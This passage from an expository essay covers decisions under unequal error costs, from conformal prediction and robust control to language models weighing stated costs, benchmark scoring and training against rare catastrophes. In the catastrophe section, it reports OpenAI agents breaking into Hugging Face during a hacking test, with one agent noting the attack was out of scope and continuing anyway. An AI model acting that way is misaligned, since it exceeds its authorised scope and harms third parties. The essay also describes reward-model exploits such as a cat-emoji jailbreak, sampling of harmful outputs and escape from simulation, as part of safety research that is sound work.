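| Worse of the two | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the prediction set contains both conditions, the rule is to order more tests. Maximising the expected score would instead mean taking no action unless the chance of COVID-19 was above 43%. In the experiment, using a calibrated model with the expected-score rule led to no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. With $\alpha$ at 2%, Kiyani and colleagues' method reduced such mistakes to below 10% and lowered the average score by less than 5%.

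The result is weaker evidence against maximizing expected value than it looks, because the prediction-set method partly made up for a table that understated the harm of a missed COVID-19 case. The table scores a missed case only 10 points below the best action, and needless tests 6 points below. If a missed case is a catastrophe, it should score much lower. With a score of −100 instead of 0, the expected-score rule would choose no action only when the risk was below about 5%.

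Like a limit on value at risk, the guarantee doesn't restrict how bad the remaining 2% of cases are. It also holds only on average over all patients. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) warns that safe decisions elsewhere can hide a dangerous action. For example, if surgery makes up 5% of decisions and half of the operations fall short of their guarantee, the overall failure rate is still 5% if the other decisions fall short 2.6% of the time.

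Zhu and colleagues therefore require the guarantee to hold separately for each action. On the same kind of X-ray data, theirs was the only method tested that met the 5% limit for every action, though its guaranteed score was slightly worse. It chose quarantine for 2.7% of patients, whereas the competing methods never chose it. The guarantee covers only a finite list of actions, so a controller that can set any level of cooling would first have to round to a fixed set of levels.

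Feedback is a harder case for both methods. A controller's actions change the data it receives next, so the minutes after a near-disaster aren't exchangeable with the calm minutes used for calibration.

### What worst-case design gives up

Robust optimisation applies the worst-case idea to planning problems in general. The NEOS Guide's *Robust Optimization* states the core requirement as a constraint that must hold for every value in an uncertainty set:

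$$\max_{a\in\mathcal U}\,a^\top x\le b.$$

Critics object that the answer depends on the choice of the set $\mathcal U$, ignores how likely each value is, and performs worse than necessary under ordinary conditions.

All three objections apply to the tank. Suppose 95% of batches have $a=1.0$, the other 5% have $a=2.0$, and the operator must use the same rule $u=-kx$ for every batch.

| How the operator chooses $k$ | $k$ | Variance, ordinary batch | Variance, rare batch | Average variance | Chance of being over 3 degrees off |
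|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate of $a$ | 1.05 | 1.00 | 10.3 | 1.47 | 2.0% |
| Lowest average variance | 1.23 | 1.06 | 2.46 | 1.13 | 0.6% |
| Worst case over 1.0 and 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.9% |
| Worst case over 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | unlimited | unlimited | 5.3% |

Acting on the mean estimate is a mistake here, even though the loss is symmetric, because the harm from a model error rises so steeply near 1. The worst-case design does better, but the setting with the lowest average variance does better still and also has the lowest chance of passing the threshold. An operator who uses the worst-case design accepts a third more variance in 95% of batches to protect the other 5%.

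The last row shows a worst-case design whose uncertainty set was too narrow. The operator followed the robust method correctly and still lost control of every rare batch. Widening the set isn't always possible. If $a$ could be anything from 1.0 to 3.0, no single value of $k$ would keep the system stable across that whole range.

Rough probabilities can be useful. An operator who chose 1.23 believing that 5% of batches were the rare kind would still have a lower average variance than the worst-case operator for any true share up to about 20%. Worst-case design is more attractive when nobody can estimate the share even that roughly.

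Robust solutions can be too conservative, so *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) lets the planner choose how many uncertain quantities may take their worst values at once. Suppose ten heaters warm the tank, and each can be off by one degree either way. Designing for the full worst case requires a margin of 10 degrees. But if the errors are independent and equally likely to be one degree up or down, their total exceeds a margin of 6 degrees only about 1% of the time, because they rarely all point the same way. With 100 such heaters, the worst case is 100 degrees, but the total exceeds a margin of 24 less than 1% of the time. These smaller margins rely on the errors being independent, and would be too small if a faulty power supply pushed all the heaters up together.

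## Getting language models to act on unequal costs

In the examples so far, a model made a prediction and a person or a controller accounted for the costs of errors. Many people now ask a language model for the decision itself, such as whether a sick child needs to go to hospital tonight. The model then has to supply the decision rule as well as the prediction, although its main training loss doesn't include those costs.

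### What next-token training rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it gives a probability to every possible next token at each position in a huge collection of text. The loss is cross-entropy, averaged over the tokens that actually came next.

The loss doesn't depend on what anyone might do after reading the text. Suppose 10% of texts that begin "The tablets are" continue with "yellow", and 10% of texts that begin "The maximum daily dose is" continue with "50 mg". If a model gives either continuation a probability of 5% instead of 10%, its expected loss on that text rises by the same 0.021 nats, even though the first error misdescribes a tablet and the second could lead to a wrong dose.

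Even an ideal model's next-token probabilities also describe text, and match the probabilities of events only as far as the text does. News reports mention plane crashes far more often than safe landings, so a model that predicts news reports perfectly will make crashes look common. Similarly, pretraining teaches a model what authors tend to write in answer to a question about rain, but it doesn't test whether rain follows 30% of the time when the model answers "30%".

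There is good reason to expect language models to assign accurate probabilities to text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining should leave a model roughly calibrated. If the model gave too much total probability to the responses it rates as likely, scaling all those probabilities down would lower the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement. They reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers.

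A calibrated model can still state many falsehoods. Other people's birthdays don't help a model predict the birthday of someone it has barely read about. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong.

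The model could avoid giving wrong birthdays by always answering "I don't know", but this would predict the text poorly, because people who write down a birthday usually know the date. Penalising wrong dates more heavily would not give the model the correct ones, though it could teach the model to abstain.

### Whether a model can follow the decision rule

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested whether small language models can apply costs stated in a prompt. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loans, hospital readmissions and machine failures, and described each in prose.

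One case is a 27-year-old university student with no scholarship who has passed none of nine courses. The model must give the probability that the student will drop out and decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Support is worthwhile when the probability of dropping out is above $100/(100+1{,}000)$, or 0.091, by the threshold rule from the earlier section on decision rules.

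Suppose the model estimates an 85% risk that a student will drop out. Offering support has an expected cost of 15, compared with 850 for doing nothing. If the two costs were swapped, the threshold for offering support would be 90.9%. Support would have an expected cost of 150 and doing nothing 85, so the model should do nothing, even though the student is just as likely to drop out.

A model can fail here in two ways. It might raise its estimate from 85% to 95% when it sees the swapped costs, although the evidence about the student hasn't changed. Or it might keep the estimate at 85% and offer support anyway. The researchers measured the two failures separately:

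- *Belief distortion error* is the average change between the probability that a model gives when it sees only the evidence and the one it gives when it also sees the costs.
- *Belief-conditional decision error* is the share of decisions that contradict the probability stated in the same response.

Some of the change in the stated probability is noise, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The researchers therefore averaged five answers to get the first probability, and estimated how much change noise alone would produce. If single answers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, noise produces an average change of about 4.4 points. An observed change of 10 points then corresponds to an excess of $\sqrt{10^2-4.4^2}$, or about 9 points.

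The experiment used five pairs of costs, with thresholds from 0.091 to 0.909, and eight ways of describing each decision. At the lowest threshold, which is also the threshold for the offer of academic support, an insurance version offers a payout of 1,100 for a premium of 100, and a betting version offers a net win of 1,000 for a stake of 100. With two repetitions, the 200 cases gave 16,000 decision prompts per prompting style. The six models came from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, and the largest had 12 billion parameters.

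When the models had to answer without showing any reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities, compared with half for random choices. Larger models did barely better. The costs also shifted the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 points more than noise would explain. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradiction rate to 5–8% for three of the larger models, but the rate was still 15–50% for the smaller ones.

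The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on a small set of examples. Each target answer paired the model's original probability with the action that probability implied. Some versions were trained to give only the answer and others to show their reasoning. When trained to show their reasoning, the three strongest models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases where the type of description was familiar. In the versions trained to give only the answer, the excess shift in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points.

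This fine-tuning used ordinary next-token cross-entropy loss, with no extra weight on any kind of error. The models learned to act on unequal costs because the training examples contained the costs and the right actions. This is evidence that asymmetric decisions don't require an asymmetric loss.

The training carried over well to new subjects. For five of the six models trained to give only the answer, the rate of contradictory decisions in five unseen domains was within 3 percentage points of the rate in familiar ones. The training carried over less well to new ways of describing the costs. When it left out a whole class of descriptions, such as both insurance and intervention, the answer-only models still contradicted themselves in 16–43% of cases. Three of the models trained to reason did worse on such descriptions than they had with step-by-step prompting before fine-tuning. The models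 had therefore learned the rule only partly, and a hospital that described its costs in an unusual way could lose much of the benefit.

A model can also score well on these measures and still make bad decisions. If it gives the failing student a 5% chance of dropping out and offers no support because that is below the 9.1% threshold, its decision is consistent with its estimate but probably wrong. The researchers deliberately trained for consistency and never used the true outcomes as targets.

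### When a cost is missing

In half of a second set of prompts, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the dropout case, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a statement that the intervention would take about 45 minutes. The correct response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

Without fine-tuning or step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11–43% of cases. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. After fine-tuning, the smallest Gemma model reached 85% and the others at least 93%.

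When both costs were present, the fine-tuned models made worse decisions, choosing wrongly in 12–27% of cases. Yamin and colleagues therefore split the work between two models. The first checked for missing costs and passed complete cases to the second, which was trained only on decisions. This gave the best overall accuracy for five of the six base models, at 88–99%.

The rule against deciding when a cost is missing is stricter than good practice requires. If the student's risk is 95% and a missed dropout costs 1,000, doing nothing is better only if unnecessary support costs more than 19,000. An adviser who knows that the support takes 45 minutes can rule that out. A useful model would calculate how high the missing cost must be to change the decision, and ask for it only if a cost that high was plausible.

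### What larger models do with stated costs

Three related 2026 papers tested larger models on medical decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's decision carries information about the patient that its stated probability doesn't. If it doesn't, then among patients with the same stated probability, those the model diagnoses as ill should be no more likely to be ill than the others.

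All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, though the stronger models failed by a small margin. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A doctor who applies her own threshold to the stated probability therefore loses some of the model's information, but not much if the model is strong.

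In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred the costs that best explained each model's probabilities and decisions. The models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or decline to decide. The costs the models stated when asked predicted only 24–58% of their decisions, while the costs inferred from their behaviour predicted 61–82%. Asking a model is therefore a poor way to find out how it weighs errors.

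Telling the models which costs to use helped only partly. The inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of the settings tested with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Some models almost always declined to decide when the prompt gave no costs. Putting a probability in the prompt made them more decisive, so information meant to change only the prediction also changed how they weighed the options.

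The third paper, on emergency triage, covers newer models. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised 48% of the emergencies in a set of written cases and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. It told some patients with life-threatening conditions to see a doctor within a day or two.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that much of the problem lay in how the service weighed the two errors rather than in poor medical knowledge. They tested the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families on the same cases, asking for probabilities and decisions in separate prompts. The four main models all ranked patients well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.95–0.99. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times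 as costly as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

That result seems better than their explanation would lead us to expect, because lowering a threshold normally causes more false alarms as well as catching more emergencies. The service also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate, which Yamin and colleagues suggest may reflect inconsistent decisions. The service's instructions, which they could not see, may also have contributed. The main comparison included 64 emergencies, but these probably describe only four different patients, because the original study wrote 16 variants of each patient's story. A larger set of 1,248 cases, with a broader definition of emergency, showed a similar pattern.

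With the larger set, they stated seven cost ratios in the prompt, from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek V4 models hardly adjusted to them without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction, but by less than the ratios required, especially at the extremes. A hospital that wants a 100-to-1 ratio could therefore get a much less cautious model than it asked for without noticing.

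Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so applying the textbook threshold to them can fail. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from cases that local doctors have reviewed. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, patients should go to hospital when their true risk is above about 9%. Suppose the reviewed cases show that patients to whom the model gives a 30% risk have a true risk of 9%. The referral threshold should then be a model-given risk of 30%, rechecked when the model or the patient population changes.

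### Why most tests reward guessing

Deciding whether to answer a question also involves unequal costs. Someone who hears "I don't know" can look elsewhere, while someone who gets a confident wrong answer may act on it. Most tests of language models don't account for this difference.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench. Nine gave a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

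If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns an average of $p$ points under the usual scoring, and abstaining earns zero. Guessing is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random. Now suppose a wrong answer loses $k$ points. Answering earns an average of

$$p-(1-p)k,$$

which is above zero when $p>k/(1+k)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence target $t$, the examiner sets $k/(1+k)=t$, which gives

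$$k=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The September 2025 version of the paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 50 questions, 60% on each of another 30 and 10% on each of the last 20. The table shows its average total score under three policies.

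| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer all 100 | Answer the 80 it is likelier to get right than wrong | Answer only the 50 surest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 35 | 51 | 45 |
| 75% | 3 | −30 | 22 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | −225 | −65 | 25 |

Under ordinary scoring, answering everything wins by two points, at the price of 18 more wrong answers than the second policy gives.

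Kalai and colleagues propose stating the target and the penalty in each question of established benchmarks, instead of only in separate tests of truthfulness. If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to guess how cautious the model should be, and no single level of caution suits every test. If the question includes it, one model can adjust to each target, much as hospitals can apply different thresholds to the same probabilities. An evaluator can then repeat the questions at several targets. At a 90% target, for instance, at least 90% of the model's answers, not counting abstentions, should be correct.

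The point about scoring is simple arithmetic. The larger claim, that these scores are why finished models keep guessing, depends on how developers respond to leaderboards. The paper supports this claim with an analogy to students sitting exams, but does not test it by training models under different scoring rules.

### What happens when the reward changes

Other researchers have put similar penalties into reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods that give a reward for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. TruthRL sets the penalty equal to the reward, which makes 50% the break-even confidence. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty.

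A fixed penalty builds one level of caution into the model, so a user whose errors have different costs needs another model. The 2026 paper proposes RLEC, a method that lets the user control the confidence target. In its experiments, RLEC largely preserved general abilities and achieved competitive calibration without a separate decision system or later recalibration.

An examiner can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $r$, answering has the higher expected reward only when the model's confidence is above $r$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. These results show that the reward can change how often a model guesses,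 but they are weaker evidence about why commercial models guess, because the developers of those models also use many other rewards.

Developers also reward qualities other than correctness. Many use a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that if the reward model scores long, confident answers higher than accurate ones, training will push the language model towards detailed fabrications. Changing how a public benchmark is scored would not remove that incentive.

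Confidence targets treat all wrong answers alike, so a model loses as many points for a wrong birthday as for a dangerous dose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and say penalties based on real harm would be ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. The targets also treat every abstention alike, even though declining to name a birthday does no harm and declining to advise a patient with failing lungs may be as bad as giving the wrong advice.

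### Separating faults of the loss from faults of the reward

A wrong or reckless answer can come from pretraining, from rewards in later training, or from the step that turns probabilities into actions. A larger penalty for errors helps with only some of these, so finding the source first is worthwhile.

| What an evaluator observes | Likely source | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets rare facts wrong both before and after later training | Missing information | Letting the model search for facts, or training it to abstain |
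| The model is calibrated after pretraining but overconfident when finished | Later rewards | Penalising wrong answers more than abstentions |
| Stated probabilities rank cases well but are too high or too low | Calibration | Choosing the threshold from reviewed cases |
| Decisions contradict the stated probabilities | Decision step | Step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning or a threshold applied outside the model |

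The sources can overlap. For example, search supplies missing facts, but ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Outsiders can make most of these checks by asking the model for probabilities and decisions in separate prompts. They usually need the developer's help to compare a model before and after the training that follows pretraining, because companies rarely give the public access to the pretrained versions of their strongest models.

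## Training and testing AI systems against rare catastrophic failures

Penalties for wrong answers work when a model gives wrong answers often enough during training to learn from them. Some failures are too rare for that, and too harmful to allow even once. An example is a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph on a residential street and hitting a pedestrian.

Good average performance gives little assurance against a rare catastrophic failure. By the $3/n$ rule, a million test cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million on cases of the same kind, and they give no evidence about cases that the test distribution leaves out.

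### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed a formulation of the problem that doesn't depend on which cases are common. An agent acts over a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a record of what the agent observed and did. During training, an oracle, such as a human reviewer, can judge whether any given record is catastrophic. The record can be invented, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the real world.

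Once the agent is in use, it can't consult the oracle, because nobody has time to review each action first. A single catastrophe then counts as complete failure. An evaluator judges the training method by the probability of catastrophe and the total reward if no catastrophe happens. The agent has to do about as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. Christiano assumes that at least one such policy exists, whatever happens.

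With unlimited calls to the oracle, the developer could search every possible environment for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, add the record of that catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds nothing. But the number of possible environments grows exponentially with the number of observations. For 300 yes/no observations, there are about $2\times10^{90}$ possible sequences.

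Christiano's practical substitute is adversarial training, in which a second AI system plays the part of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. He warned that this has serious problems and probably wouldn't work on its own. A catastrophe that the adversary can't find may still happen in the real world. The oracle that judges the system's actions can also fail, because a powerful system's harmful actions might look harmless to a human reviewer. Christiano therefore wanted the oracle to be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the system in training.

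Commenters on the proposal questioned the assumption that a safe policy exists. If the environment can do anything and the oracle's verdict depends only on outcomes, some environments will produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does. Christiano's definition avoids part of this problem, because a record counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in response to plausible observations.

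The comments also included an objection that the method may be unnecessary. A corrigible agent is, roughly, one that helps people oversee and correct it. According to the objection, even a corrigible agent with limited abilities would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice. Stronger guarantees would be welcome, but developers could aim for corrigibility alone if those guarantees proved too difficult or expensive.

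This reply is plausible for catastrophes that are easy to recognise, such as hitting a pedestrian. But it assumes that the agent stays corrigible on rare inputs, which good average performance can't show either. Recognising a bad action also may not be enough to prevent it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that noted that the attack was outside its intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

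### Why tiny tolerated risks break the usual guarantees

Another approach is to put a very high price on catastrophe instead of forbidding it. *Online Learning 2*, a post that describes an idea of the AI researcher Jessica Taylor's, does this for a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. If an option has reward $R$ and catastrophe probability $C$, both between 0 and 1, its net payoff is

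$$M=R-\frac{C}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerated risk. If $\tau$ is $10^{-20}$, a catastrophe probability of $10^{-20}$ is enough to cancel the largest possible reward.

This price makes the usual guarantees useless. Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, has a regret over $T$ choices among $K$ options of at most

$$2B\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{TK\ln K},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible payoffs. With ten options, a million choices and ordinary payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is about 12,600, or 1.3% of the most that anyone could earn. With $\tau=10^{-20}$, the range is about $10^{20}$ and the bound grows in proportion. It would then permit an average catastrophe probability of 1.3% per choice. The learner would need about $10^{42}$ choices to bring the bound down to one unit of payoff per choice.

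The remedy begins with a cap on the penalty:

$$S=R-\min\left(\frac{C}{\tau},\,z\right).$$

With $z=10$, payoffs range from −10 to 1. An option whose risk reaches the cap scores at most −9, so it still ranks below any safe option. The learner can no longer distinguish a dangerous option from an extremely dangerous one, but it should reject both.

Catastrophes remain hard to find even with the cap. If one input in a million triggers a catastrophe, a tester who samples inputs at random needs about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophe. The learner in *Online Learning 2* therefore also samples from a guess about where catastrophes are likely. If 1% of the samples from that guess are dangerous inputs, about 300 samples are enough. The guess only needs "a grain of truth", meaning that it understates the share of any dangerous input by at most a known factor. The number of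 samples needed then depends on that factor instead of on $1/\tau$.

In this version, the learner makes its mistakes in simulation or under human review, then picks one option to use for real. A later version removes the separate practice phase. At each step the learner either acts or runs a check, which earns no reward. It always checks when an option's risk is above the cap, so it never takes those options for real. Regret and the number of checks both grow like $T^{5/6}$, whatever the value of $\tau$. Ignoring constants, the learner checks one step in ten over a million steps, and one in a hundred over a trillion.

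These guarantees rest on demanding assumptions. At least one option must carry no risk, which may be true of a robot that can stand still but not of a car in traffic. Someone must supply either a guess about every option that is at least partly right, or estimates that never understate how often to check. Failures during practice must also be harmless. *Online Learning 2* warns that the method stops working if the AI system can escape its simulation, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

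### When an accurate reward model produces a bad policy

Developers of language models rarely have an oracle for catastrophes, so they usually rely on a reward model trained on human judgements, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a reward model with a low average error leads to good behaviour. They use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where the reward model is accurate on its data but the policy trained with that model has high regret.

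In an example from Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper, a chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The reward model's training data contain many ordinary harmful answers but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. With some invented numbers, the mismatch looks like this:

| Answer | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 1 | 1 |
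| Harmful, ordinary wording | 9.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, with cat emoji | 0.01% | 0 | 1.1 |

The average error is only $0.0001\times1.1$, or 0.00011. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the emoji answer. Its regret is 1 on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

A sufficiently low average error does rule this out, as long as the data give every action in every situation some probability. Fluri and colleagues prove that regret stays below $L$ if the average error, as a fraction of the reward's range, is at most an $\varepsilon$ that satisfies

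$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{range}\,J}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\cdot D_{\min}\cdot L.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards, $\mathrm{range}\,J$ is the gap in total reward between the best and worst policies, and $\mathrm{range}\,R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest single rewards. $D_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest case in the data.

In the chatbot example, there is no future reward, both ranges are 1, and the rarest case has a share of 0.0001. For $L=1$, the formula requires an error below about 0.00007. The true limit is 0.0001, because the emoji answer's score must rise by 1 to match the refusal's. A real chatbot has far more possible answers, and the rarest may have a share of $10^{-12}$ or less, but nobody can train a reward model to the accuracy that would require.

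If the permitted error $\varepsilon$ is fixed in advance, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe, for example, if some policy has high regret and uses only actions whose total share of the data is below $\varepsilon$. No distribution is safe if there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ high-regret policies with no actions in common. With a permitted error of 1%, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer are enough, because at least one of them must make up 1% or less of any dataset.

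Developers usually add regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, normally the language model before RLHF. With the usual penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{\hat R/\lambda}$, where $\hat R$ is the learned reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Suppose the reference probabilities match the shares in the table and $\lambda=0.1$. The policy then gives the emoji answer 0.03% of the time, so regularisation prevents the failure. But if the reward model had scored that answer at 2.4 instead of 1.1, the policy would give it 99% of the time, and the average error would still be only 0.00024.

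To overcome the penalty, an answer with reference probability $p$ needs a score about $\lambda\ln(1/p)$ higher than the refusal's. That adds an average error of roughly

$$p\left(1+\lambda\ln\frac1p\right),$$

which shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes rarer. Regularisation therefore doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF, which applies when every prompt has some bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give. Their positive result for regularised training is that, with a small enough error, the trained policy has lower regret than the reference model, unless the reference model was already the best policy under the penalty.

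All these results concern the worst case. A dataset counts as unsafe if even one possible reward model fits it well and leads to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that model. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in ordinary wording may well penalise the emoji version too. In the summary, Fluri therefore calls the results weak evidence that current alignment methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

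### Averaging, distribution shift and wrong objectives

Rare failures have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | How the failure arises | How to recognise it | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The training data contain the failure, but it barely affects the average | Giving the recorded failures more weight reduces it | Weighted or tail-sensitive training |
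| Distribution shift | The system meets or produces cases that the data lack | Weighting existing cases does little, but adding new ones helps | Adversarial search, sampling risky inputs |
| Wrong objective | The reward favours harmful behaviour even on well-covered cases | More training makes the behaviour worse | Correcting the reward, limiting what the agent can gain |

The emoji answer is mainly a case of distribution shift, because training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model has rarely seen. Averaging also contributes. If a developer noticed the few emoji answers in the data and weighted them a thousand times as heavily, the error would be hard to miss.

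The agent that attacked Hugging Face had noted that the attack was out of scope, so more examples labelled "out of scope" might not have changed what it did. Its failure looks more like a case of a wrong objective.

### Estimating the probability of a harmful answer

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the next will be safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions from a standard test, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. For each question, they compared the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

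| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, single answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of questions with no harmful answers would appear to have at least one. The right-hand column could therefore overstate the problem, but the large differences between models suggest that false alarms don't fully explain the results.

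Drawing 10,000 samples for every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They then sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it:

$$\hat Q=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

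Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of answer $x_i$ under the original and unsafe models, $k$ is the number of samples, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers and the unsafe model does so half the time. In 500 samples, the original model would probably give no harmful answers. The unsafe model would give about 250, with an average weight $p/q$ of 0.0002, so the estimate would be close to the true rate of 0.0001.

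If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, the weights become very uneven and the estimate becomes unreliable. Angell and colleagues therefore mixed the two models' predictions, or let the unsafe version write only the start of each answer. They chose the settings using 10% of the questions.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But direct sampling is a poor benchmark for the rarest answers, because one harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out questions for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, so an estimate such as $5\times10^{-12}$, which the method gave for Phi-4 on one question, has no direct check. If the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely reproduces, the estimate can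 be far too low without any warning.

Small changes in wording also changed the results. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 questions. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most dangerous rewording. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when someone asks the same question in different words.

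Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded questions and reliably predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. But rewordings of the same question could fall on both sides of the split, so the test was easier than predicting risks on unfamiliar subjects. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

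### Training a model so that its worst failures are predictable

A developer may test a model on a million prompts before it receives ten billion from users. Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed extrapolating from the test prompts that came closest to failure. Each prompt gets a risk score, such as $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a harmful response. For many models, each tenfold increase in rarity raises the highest scores by about the same amount.

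Suppose one prompt in 10 scores above −3, which means about a two-in-a-billion chance of a harmful response, and one in 100 scores above −2.5, which means about five in a million. Extending the line gives −2 for one prompt in 1,000 and −1.5 for one in 10,000, and a score of −1.5 means a 1.1% chance of harm. Developers could use a test on 100 prompts to predict a danger that none of them showed directly.

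The extrapolation fails if the test lacks a rare and especially dangerous kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) checked it on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. No forecasting method can correct this error if a model's scores on common prompts contain little information about its scores on rare ones.

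Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stood in for actual use. They used the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large one, and trained the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

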